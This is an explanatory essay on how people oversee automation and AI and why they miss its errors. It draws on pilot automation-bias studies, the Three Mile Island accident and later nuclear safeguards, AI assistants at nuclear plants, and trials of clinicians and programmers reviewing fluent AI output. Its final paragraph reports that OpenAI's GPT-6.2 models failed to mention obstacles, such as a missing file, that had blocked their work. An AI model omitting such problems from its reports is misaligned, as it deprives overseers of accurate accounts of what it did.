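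Shutting down an engine that may be on fire can be a sensible precaution, but in doing so these pilots broke a rule they accepted. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Some pilots also misremembered what they had seen. Mosier and colleagues found that when these pilots described their decisions, they were likely to recall cues that would be expected in a real fire but had not been present. An investigator who asks a pilot "What did you check?" may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer. A doctor who signs a form to confirm that they reviewed a scan could also be sincerely mistaken.

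The researchers had also told some of the pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. This correlation, found after the fact, gives some support to the view that responsibility makes professionals careful, but careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

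In her report to NASA, Skitka describes a test of whether pilots who follow a false instruction have failed to look at the other indicators or have seen them and dismissed them. Seventy students imagined that a computer was reporting a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They read how reliable each source was and then chose which engine to shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who obey a false instruction have usually not looked at the contrary evidence.

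Students choosing on paper are in a very different situation from pilots with a fire warning, and the doctors in the heart-sound experiment did seem to dismiss evidence they had just heard. But a faint murmur is much easier to doubt than a gauge reading. Where the contrary evidence is as clear as a gauge reading, putting it next to the message, or having a computer compare the two, should help a good deal.

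### Whether a second person helps

A second pilot may not be an independent check on automation. Skitka had 144 students do the flight task from her earlier experiment, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. The automated aid failed to report six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Across all the crews, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the unreported events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either figure.

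If one student misses 31% of the unreported events, and a partner independently misses them at the same rate, the pair should miss about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. A drop that large would probably have shown up with 48 crews in each group, but it did not. One reason may be that both members relied on the same aid and were reassured when it gave no alert. People also tend to put in less effort when they share a task.

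The experiment made monitoring difficult for the second person, who had to solve multiplication problems at the same time. The students also lacked an airline crew's training in calling out deviations. Skitka mentions a parallel simulator study in which professional pilots made the same kinds of error in crews of two, but no pilots in that study flew alone, so its results don't show how much the second pilot contributed. Flight 1951 crashed with three pilots in the cockpit, one of them there specifically to observe.

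Training helped a little more. Students who learned about both kinds of error followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one produced a significant improvement. None of the training reduced how many events students missed, perhaps because nothing shows them where to look when the aid is silent.

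The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires at least two pilots on US airline flights. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published research on leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. EASA concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could adequately show that this is as safe as having two pilots on duty, because the lone pilot might, for example, fall ill or get drowsy. These risks make a second pilot valuable even if two people looking at the same screen are not much better than one at spotting its errors.

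EASA and the FAA are both approaching AI in stages. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation, covering systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours introducing AI gradually and distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use.

### What a comparison needs

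Comparison works well for altimeters because height is a single number with a true value, and two instruments can measure it at the same moment. Engineers can decide in advance how large a gap to tolerate and what the aircraft should do when the gap is larger. Van Paassen and colleagues would call such a task relatively closed, meaning that it interacts with the world in a few ways that designers can define and measure. Their example of a task that people can safely leave to a machine is engine control, where the software is so reliable that pilots could not make the flight safer by taking over. Driving in street traffic is far more open, because a designer cannot list everything that may happen.

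The clinic with the heart-sound software has some tasks of each kind. If a new microphone is distorting the recordings, the clinic could record the same heart with a different device and have a computer compare the two signals, much as it would compare two altimeters. But if both recordings are good and the software has misclassified them, the signals will still agree. The clinic would need another way to establish whether the valve leaks, such as an ultrasound scan, and someone would have to decide which patients get one.

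## How nuclear plants guard against false indications

A nuclear plant can survive some faults that its operators have not understood, because a reactor is fairly safe once it is shut down with water covering the core. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state. Many of the protections plants use today date from 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania trusted a misleading indicator light and a small fault became a partial meltdown.

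### Three Mile Island: a valve that had not closed

The reactor heated water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer controlled that pressure, and a relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high. Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor water grew hotter, the pressure rose, the relief valve opened and the reactor shut down, all automatically and within about eight seconds. A reactor keeps giving off heat after it shuts down, so the core still needed cooling water.

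At Three Mile Island, the relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost more than a third of its water. The President's Commission on the accident found that the valve's indicator light showed only that a signal had been sent to close it. The light was working properly, but it looked the same whether the valve had closed or jammed. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, says in a summary of the accident that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy" for the valve's position.

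The operators could have discovered the leak from other readings, including the temperature of the drain pipe beyond the valve, which would rise if steam escaped. Under one emergency procedure, 200°F meant that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe was normally close to 200°F. The shift supervisor recalled seeing about 230°F and attributed it to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. (The recorded temperature reached 285°F.) In signal detection terms, the old leak had brought the "valve shut" and "valve open" readings closer together, which made the pipe temperature a much weaker clue.

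During the accident, steam bubbles forming in the reactor pushed water up into the pressurizer. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rise and wrongly concluded that the reactor had plenty of water. No gauge showed the level in the reactor itself, because it was always full in normal operation, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

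The operators had been trained to avoid filling the pressurizer completely, since this makes the pressure hard to control. When emergency pumps started automatically and the water level kept rising, they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

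Pressure was falling while the water level rose, a combination that should have suggested a leak. The crew had never seen this in the plant or in training, and it was also new to a senior engineer who arrived at 4:45 a.m. The crew was also dealing with more than 100 alarms, and the printer that recorded them was running more than an hour and a half behind.

A crew can see several good clues that a valve is open and still wrongly believe it is shut. Suppose the light makes the operators 95% sure that the valve is shut, or odds of 19 to 1. A clue that is three times as likely with an open valve reduces the odds to about 6 to 1, so it is still reasonable to think the valve is shut. Four such clues, if they are independent, make it more than 4 to 1 that the valve is open. But operators who explain away each clue as it arrives, and then forget it, never combine the evidence.

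At 6:22 a.m. the operators closed the block valve, a backup on the same pipe as the relief valve, and stopped the leak. It is unclear whose idea this was. Shortly after 6 a.m., a representative of the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had asked on a conference call whether the block valve was shut. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. The first two accounts suggest that it helped to hear from someone who had not spent two hours believing that the relief valve was shut. The operators still did not turn the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour.

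The crew were not unusually careless. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The pressurizer level rose there too, and those operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. There were no serious consequences because the reactor was at only 9% power and the block valve was closed after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility also saw the danger, but nobody passed the warnings on to the plants.

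### Acting before anyone understands the fault

After the accident, the NRC required plants to install a direct indication of whether each relief valve is open, such as a position sensor on the valve or a flow detector in the pipe beyond it. This fixes the misleading light, but some other instrument may mislead operators in a way nobody has foreseen. The changes to procedures, displays and staffing help with a wider range of errors, because they don't depend on knowing in advance which reading will be wrong.

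In 1979, operators had to diagnose an accident before they could choose a procedure, so a crew that had wrongly ruled out a leak would not open the procedure for one. According to the President's Commission, even the procedure for a stuck-open relief valve omitted the fact that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve. The procedures that replaced these start from symptoms, such as pressure and temperature readings, and lead operators to actions that keep the core cool whatever the cause.

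One of the most useful symptoms is the subcooling margin, which is how far the water in the reactor is below its boiling point at the current pressure:

$$\Delta T_{\text{sub}} = T_{\text{boil}}(P) - T_{\text{coolant}}$$

At 2,200 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 650°F, so water at 580°F is about 70°F below boiling. If a leak lowers the pressure to 1,000 pounds per square inch, the boiling point falls to about 545°F. Water at 580°F would then boil, even though its temperature has not changed.

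Under symptom-based procedures, operators may reduce emergency cooling only if the margin is large enough and other conditions hold, such as steady or rising pressure. At Three Mile Island, the water reached its boiling point five and a half minutes into the accident, about a minute after the operators cut the flow. The newer rule would have required them to leave the pumps on because the pressure was falling and the margin was shrinking, even though they thought the relief valve was shut. Like the 1,000-foot rule for landings, this rule protects only a crew that follows it. It also depends on instruments, so a false temperature or pressure reading could make the margin look safe. That is one reason to require several conditions at once.

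To deal with the confusion caused by alarms, the NRC required a display that shows the few most important facts together, including whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether the core is being cooled and whether the cooling system is intact. The display lets operators see that the core is getting too little cooling before they know which of several hundred components has failed.

The NRC also required each shift to have a technical adviser, an engineer who would help assess an accident without working the controls. An adviser may find it easier to question the crew's plan if they have not been carrying it out. In 1985 the NRC began letting plants give the adviser's job to one of the shift's licensed supervisors, which seems to give up part of that advantage. As with a second pilot, an adviser who sees only the crew's displays may make the same mistake as the crew.

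Automatic protection can work even if nobody questions anything. In a typical design, four separate channels of sensors monitor the reactor, and it shuts down if any two pass a limit. The system fails only if three or more channels fail to respond. If each channel fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, the chance of this is

$$4(0.01)^3(0.99) + (0.01)^4 \approx 0.000004$$

or about four in a million. A shared cause, such as the same software fault in every channel, would make joint failure much more likely, as it does for aircraft sensors. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, lists the traditional defences for these safety systems as diversity, analog backup and formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design behaves as specified. Bye is chief scientist of the Halden project in Norway, which has long studied how people and technology work together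 in control rooms.

Automatic protection started the pumps at Three Mile Island, and the operators turned them down. Plants could prevent this by removing the operators' control over the pumps, but pumping in too much water also causes problems, and operators may need to stop it. The symptom-based rules are a compromise that lets operators override the protection, but only if they meet conditions that don't depend on what they believe has gone wrong.

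### Two operators and false-normal readings

*Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) tested what happens when instruments falsely indicate that all is well. The researchers, from Sandia National Laboratories, were interested in cyber-attacks such as the Stuxnet worm, which damaged an Iranian nuclear facility and made the control-room displays mimic normal operation.

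Two licensed operators, one acting as supervisor, worked in a full-scale simulated control room in Idaho. In one type of scenario, based on Three Mile Island, the relief valve stuck open. In the other, two valves opened and let high-pressure water into a cooling system too weak to hold it. The operators faced each type once with true readings and twice with some indicators falsely showing normal conditions. Other malfunctions between these scenarios made it harder for the operators to guess what was coming.

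The core had enough cooling in all six scenarios, and the operators kept the plant safe without first working out which readings were false. They said their job was to follow the procedures, and that they did not usually try to diagnose a fault until the plant was stable. They noticed that some indicators did not respond as expected to their actions, and joked that one scenario "could be a cyber-attack".

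This gives some support to the view that safety should not depend on noticing the error, but it is very weak evidence of how often the approach works, because it comes from only one crew. Even if the four scenarios with false readings had been independent tests, four successes would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%, since a crew that failed that often would still succeed four times in a row about 5% of the time. The scenarios were less informative than independent tests because the same two people took part in all four.

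The simulator's safety systems also took some actions automatically, and Adams and colleagues credit the result to the operators and these systems together. It is unclear whether either would have been enough alone. The comparison with true readings is even less reliable, because the operators faced those scenarios on the first day, when they were still learning the panels. They also tried to diagnose the faults that day, and only later went back to just following procedures. In some ways the test was harder than real work, because a normal crew has at least three people and can ask colleagues elsewhere in the plant what they see.

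### Displays that reveal what the automation is doing

Designers could also make false beliefs less likely by displaying more about the automation. The Three Mile Island light showed only a command, and a better display would also show the command's effect. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested this idea with licensed crews in a full-scope plant simulator.

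The first two experiments concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers that regulate equipment and interlocks that block an action until certain conditions hold. Much of this automation is normally hidden. Crews performed better when the displays showed what it was doing. In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays. Showing crews what it was doing did not produce the same benefit.

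A likely reason is that the two kinds of automation require different checks. An operator who sees that an interlock is holding a valve shut has learned why the valve won't move. An operator who sees that the automation has reached step 12 of a procedure still has to work out whether it is the right procedure, which requires a separate view of the plant's condition. The experiments did not test this explanation, and Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers should be cautious about extending the principle to automation that acts more like an agent. (Other researchers dispute the pair's 2020 finding that more automation did not leave crews worse off when it failed.)

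Automating procedures does not always make the operator's job easier. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of automating emergency procedures in a simulator. In "management by consent", the automation waits for the operator's approval before it acts. In "management by exception", it acts unless the operator objects. Management by exception sped up some responses, but in some scenarios it also increased operators' workload and sense of time pressure, particularly on simpler tasks. This matters for unsignalled errors because, under management by exception, the automation carries out any faulty step the operator misses, and the operator may not have time to check a step before it happens. Under management by consent, the operator can withhold approval until the check is done.

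### Where plants use AI now

Most US plants can now use AI assistants, but mainly for paperwork. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which reported that AI was offered at nearly all 94 US reactors in 2026 and accepted at most of them. According to the magazine, humans oversee the language models in use, which "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

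One of these products is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant. The company Atomic Canyon launched it across the US fleet in August 2026 after a six-month pilot. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), NIVA uses technical and regulatory documents to answer questions and searches records of past events at plants. Its developers worked with industry bodies including the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island.

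A tool like this could have helped in 1979, when the Davis-Besse warnings were in the files of the manufacturer and the NRC. An engineer who asked about a rising pressurizer level with falling pressure might have found them, but only if the files were in the database and someone thought to ask. If the tool misses a relevant event, the engineer may also conclude that no such event has happened, and nothing in the answer would signal this error of omission.

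*Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) describes a planned addition to NIVA, a troubleshooting assistant that would help staff draw up plans for dealing with degraded components. Engineers would have time to check such a plan, but a mistake they missed could leave a hidden fault in the plant. Three Mile Island also had a hidden fault. Two valves that should have been open were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators, possibly because nobody had reopened them after a test two days earlier, and the operators took eight minutes to notice.

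Bye argues that an AI system's safety depends on where it sits relative to the control loop, meaning the equipment and people that directly affect the reactor in real time.

| Use of AI | What limits the harm from a wrong output | Bye's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling one component, such as the water level in a tank | Limits on what the AI can affect, and separate safety systems | Possible if designers can confine and test it |
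| Emergency shutdown | Little else, since this is the backup | The field does not seem ready |
| Advising operators on alarms or the plant's condition | The operators' own judgement | Many open questions about trust |
| Searching records and supporting maintenance | Time for engineers to check | Easier to oversee, but hidden faults can reach the plant |

The required reliability explains much of this caution. Bye contrasts a language model that is right 94% of the time with nuclear process control, which needs failure rates of around one in a million. A 6% error rate is 60,000 times higher. No realistic reviewer could close that gap, since even one who caught 99% of the errors would miss 600 per million outputs. Bye therefore suggests that the safety case for a plant using AI could rest on conventional systems running in parallel, so that the plant stays safe whatever the AI does.

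The same document search would move to a different row of the table if a plant connected it to the control room and used it to advise operators during an event. Bye would then apply the stricter requirements for advisory systems. US rules also depend on the use. A plant that wants AI in a safety-related role must get the NRC's approval or document why the effect on its safety analysis would be minimal, an NRC spokesperson told Communications of the ACM.

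### Supervising reactors that mostly run themselves

Developers are also working on reactors that need much less human control. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, September 2026) reported that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically, a first for the United States. Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker NVIDIA plan to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI, according to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026).

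In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, NRC human-factors psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) expect familiar problems to get worse in such plants. They write that operators who rarely intervene can lose track of the plant's condition, then face a sudden surge of work when something goes wrong. Operators may also trust the automation too much or too little, and their manual skills may fade. Those in a remote control centre will depend entirely on their displays, whereas operators of older plants could notice an unusual vibration or sound even when a display was wrong.

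The psychologists recommend regular training and realistic simulation. Bye also suggests, as a "wild idea", having a language model mix good and bad advice at random so that operators stay alert. This is a form of seeded error, and it would be much safer to try in a simulator than in a working control room, where an operator might act on the bad advice. He also asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" Judging from Three Mile Island, the answer depends on the task. Operators can keep a core covered with water without understanding the fault, but they need some understanding of the plant to judge whether an AI's diagnosis is right.

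The NRC's new licensing rule for advanced reactors, Part 53, which it finalised in 2026, reflects this difference. It separates plants that need operators to act to limit an accident from plants that can limit one by themselves. Morrow and Hughes Green explain that this classification affects how much human-factors work a design needs. In a plant of the second kind, an operator who misses a false reading should not endanger the core. But this is true only if the designers and the regulator have analysed the plant correctly, so an error in the safety analysis matters more.

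### AI in the review of safety evidence

Regulators may also come to use AI when they check that analysis. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) of the Breakthrough Institute, a US research group, examines how AI summaries, requirement checks and anomaly flags could affect the people who review nuclear safety cases. Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence, because regulators have not yet used these tools on a large scale, and relies mostly on experiments from medicine and aviation.

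Regulatory review has some advantages over decisions made in a cockpit or a clinic. It can take months or years, several people examine the same application, and they have to write down their reasons. These safeguards could catch an error that one reviewer missed. But extra reviewers may help as little as extra people did in Skitka's flight task, and Stein warns that each reviewer may assume someone else has checked. If they all start from the same AI summary, an omission from it could mislead all of them.

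Stein worries more about the long-term effects. Reviewers may grow complacent about a tool that is usually right, and staff who stop doing the basic checks may lose the skill to recognise a bad check. The NRC has detailed guidance on how people work with automation, which it applies to the companies it regulates. Stein wants it to apply the same discipline to its own reviews.

The proposed safeguards include independent verification, links from each AI finding to the underlying evidence, and periodic manual reviews. If the reviewers had not seen the AI's output, manual reviews could reveal a hazard that the AI's summary left out, which the links would not. Manual reviews would also keep staff in practice. A regulator could compare them with AI-assisted reviews of the same application to begin to measure how many errors its usual process misses.

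## Whether fluent, confident text makes errors harder to find

A single light misled the operators at Three Mile Island about a stuck valve, and a single word from the heart-sound software misleads doctors. A language model writes whole paragraphs, and many people who study medical AI think good writing is itself a danger. They argue that readers take good prose as a sign of sound work, but a language model's prose stays good when its content is wrong. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* states as fact that errors in a fluent, convincing explanation are harder to recognise than a wrong category from an older kind of model.

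The four views first disagree on whether fluency hides errors. If it does, a hospital could help doctors by changing how the software writes, which would support the case for a better-designed review. If it doesn't, changing the style would not help, because a doctor who misses an error in polished text would have missed it in clumsy text too. The hypothesis, if true, would most weaken the view that relies on the professional's qualifications, because its supporters expect a trained doctor to judge what a text claims, however well it reads.

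### How good prose could hide an error

Fluent text might make errors harder to find, because people who write carelessly have often thought carelessly too. Suppose 5% of a hospital's discharge letters contain a serious error, and careless writing appears in 40% of those letters but only 10% of the sound ones. The careless letters then make up about 12% of all letters and contain 40% of the errors, so a senior doctor in a hurry knows which to check first. If a language model writes every letter equally well, the doctor loses that clue, even if the number of errors is the same.

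Misplaced reassurance is a smaller problem in this example. Among letters written by people, tidy writing lowers the chance of a serious error from 5% to 3.4%, so a doctor who is equally reassured by tidy writing in the AI's letters trusts them only slightly too much.

A persuasive explanation could also do harm by giving the reader reasons to accept a wrong conclusion. A doctor who reads only "pneumonia" may look at the X-ray again, but may see less need to if the text also explains that the shadow, the fever and the raised white-cell count all point to that diagnosis.

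Checking also takes time, and for a synthesis of many sources it can mean redoing the work. That would be too much even for a suspicious reader, and it would take just as long if the prose were clumsy.

### What clinicians missed in written drafts

Clinicians miss many errors in fluent text. Ashoo describes a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters. They found 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. The group did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

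Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of these on average, and only one physician addressed all four. The clinical reference service epocrates adds that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. By subtraction, in roughly a quarter of cases a physician edited the draft but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

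Neither study can show that fluent writing caused the missed errors, because neither included badly written text for comparison. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), a study of 137 trainees in general practice, fits the hypothesis poorly. GPT-4o's answers were 80.8% accurate before the trainees verified them and 80.1% afterwards. On questions about professional practice, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 44.2%. If fluent prose had only made the trainees less critical, they would have accepted the wrong answers and accuracy would have stayed at 57.0%. Since it fell, they must have rejected many correct answers, which means they were suspicious but could not tell which answers were wrong.

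*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department, where researchers randomly assigned discharge documents to a standard template or to a language model that wrote a first draft. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

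The same model made both kinds of error in the same fluent style, so fluency can't explain why doctors caught 82% of one kind and 27% of the other. A likelier reason is that an invented symptom conflicts with what the doctor remembers of the child, while a wrong expansion replaces something that was in the notes. The "FGC" mistake in the Kenyan clinics seemed easy for any clinician to spot, but less absurd expansions evidently get through. Some doctors may also have noticed a wrong expansion and not bothered to fix it. The trial's assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the final records for physicians as seriously consequential.

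Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries?* reports that 12 doctors judged summaries of 1,294 hospital stays without knowing whether GPT-4o-mini or a clinician had written them. The doctors approved 92% of the AI's summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. The AI's summaries may have given fewer signs of their errors, or they may have been better. Counting the serious errors left in the approved summaries would help to distinguish between these explanations.

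Speech-recognition errors offer a rough contrast with errors in fluent text, because they often leave a sentence that makes no sense. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers of language-model text have rarely done so well, but the notes and the reviewers were different too, so the gap can't be attributed to fluency alone. The review also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot. Missing text leaves no awkward wording to alert a reviewer, whether a person or a machine wrote the rest.

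### Whether explanations persuade doctors

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested persuasion more directly in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group had no AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each.

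| Format | Average length | Cases where GPT-4 was wrong | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 63 words | 5 of 20 | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 4 of 20 | 30.4% |
| Ranked list of five | 209 words | 7 of 20 (first on the list) | 63.3% to 80.0% |

Where the table gives a range, the lower figure is for cases in which the explanation was correct although the diagnosis was wrong.

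The radiologists followed wrong step-by-step answers about as often as wrong bare ones, which suggests that reasoned prose did not make the errors much more convincing. The ranked list did far more damage, although it contained less reasoning about each diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of alternatives. That can't fully explain the damage, because three of the seven lists with a wrong first entry had the right diagnosis lower down.

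Spitzer and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that seeing the reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors. The radiologists who saw it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a bare answer. But they were no better at resisting wrong diagnoses than the bare-answer group, as the table shows. GPT-4 was also right about one more patient when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers looked only at patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage. The trial can't establish whether seeing the reasoning helps or hinders doctors in catching errors, because there were so few wrong diagnoses and they involved different patients in each format.

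Explanations may be more dangerous for beginners. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The radiologists in the other trial averaged almost 14 years of medical experience. Perhaps people need knowledge to recognise a bad argument, in which case persuasive explanations are mainly a danger to those who could not have checked the answer anyway.

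### When every citation is sound

Ashoo's hardest case is an answer whose citations are all accurate but whose conclusion is wrong. Suppose a model recommends a blood thinner for an 84-year-old with failing kidneys and correctly cites three trials in which the drug prevented strokes, but all three trials excluded people with kidney disease. A doctor who opens each paper and finds the quoted result will be more confident in the recommendation. To find the error, the doctor has to compare the trial participants with the patient, and nothing in the citations indicates that this check is needed.

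Ashoo acknowledges that there is relatively little direct evidence on how often physicians catch errors of this kind. Many errors are cruder. In a 2026 study that Ashoo cites, the evidence supported only 60% to 65% of the content of AI-generated medical assessments, with little difference between GPT-3.5 and the much newer GPT-5. A doctor with enough time could find many of those errors by looking up the sources.

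Doctors are often short of time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study in which errors and unnecessary details in AI-drafted replies to patients added to physicians' editing. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a doctor with 30 notes a day would spend more than two hours editing them and would have a strong reason to skim.

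### Silent defects in computer programs

The most detailed evidence on where a review goes wrong comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote short Python programs. Programming is a useful stand-in for professional review because researchers can plant a defect and know exactly which test would expose it, which is seldom possible with a diagnosis. But these participants were not licensed professionals, and no patient depended on the result. Their average age was 25, and most rated their Python as intermediate.

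Each participant worked through two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. An automatic check rejected the program with the visible failure and passed the other two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions, so a pass did not mean the program was correct.

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds. Its silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

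Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 1 in 12 for a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable to 9 in 12 for the one that ignored refunds. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

People who missed a defect were usually still confident in the program, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). Average confidence in the first round was 4.12 when people had missed the defect and 4.30 when they had fixed it.

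Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each review got.

| What the participant did | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Went beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without this kind of targeted check.)

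Almost all participants did some checking, but most of the failures came from checks that could not have revealed the defect, such as rerunning an old example or asking the agent to review its own code. When a check did expose the defect, participants recognised it 30 times out of 35. By contrast, many doctors in the heart-sound experiment seem to have dismissed what they heard, although a faint murmur is much less clear evidence than a wrong balance on a screen.

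If the polished code had made people doubt what they saw, more of them would have seen a defect without recognizing it. Polish could still have made them less inclined to search, but many may not have known what to test. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

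Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the programs whose silent defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those whose defects they missed. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers find more. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indication of whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught.

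Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but the comparison with these failures is less informative than it looks. Participants could not move on until the automatic check passed, and a comment beside the failed check explained the problem. The visible defects were also cruder, such as a program that returned nothing.

A visible failure may also put people on their guard. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues take this as a hint that one success is enough to restore trust, but stress that the groups were small. The 11 cases came from six people, and a rough 95% interval around the 9% reaches 41%. The explanation is also doubtful because participants who had not yet met a visible failure in that round resolved about 39% of silent defects.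 If alertness merely wore off, detection should have fallen back to about that rate, not far below it.

The improvement between rounds seems more promising. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three programs had performed, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They checked no more often, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result is still encouraging for the proposal to seed errors and tell reviewers what they missed, especially as participants did not become noticeably less confident.

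### How well models signal their own doubt

Reviewers would have less need to read clues into the prose if the model marked the passages it was likely to have got wrong. To test whether it can, researchers compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. They sort its answers into groups by stated confidence and average the gaps, a measure known as the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

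Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of answers in the group that are correct, and conf_b is their average stated confidence. If a model states 90% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time, the calibration error is 20 percentage points. Language models often overstate their confidence, including when they assess emergency patients.

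Even perfect calibration would not be enough to help an overseer find errors. If the earlier system, with 20 wrong outputs in 1,000, gave every output a confidence of 98%, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores would not help the overseer choose which outputs to check. If it instead gave 99.5% to 800 outputs, of which 4 were wrong, and 92% to the other 200, of which 16 were wrong, its calibration error would still be zero, but the overseer could find up to 16 of the 20 errors by checking the 200 lower-confidence outputs. The remaining four would be harder to catch than before, like errors that a warning light fails to mark.

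Models also leave out problems they encounter. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The hospital equivalent would be a tidy summary that doesn't mention that last week's blood results failed to load. Better calibration would not necessarily fix this, since everything the model did write could be correct. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions.

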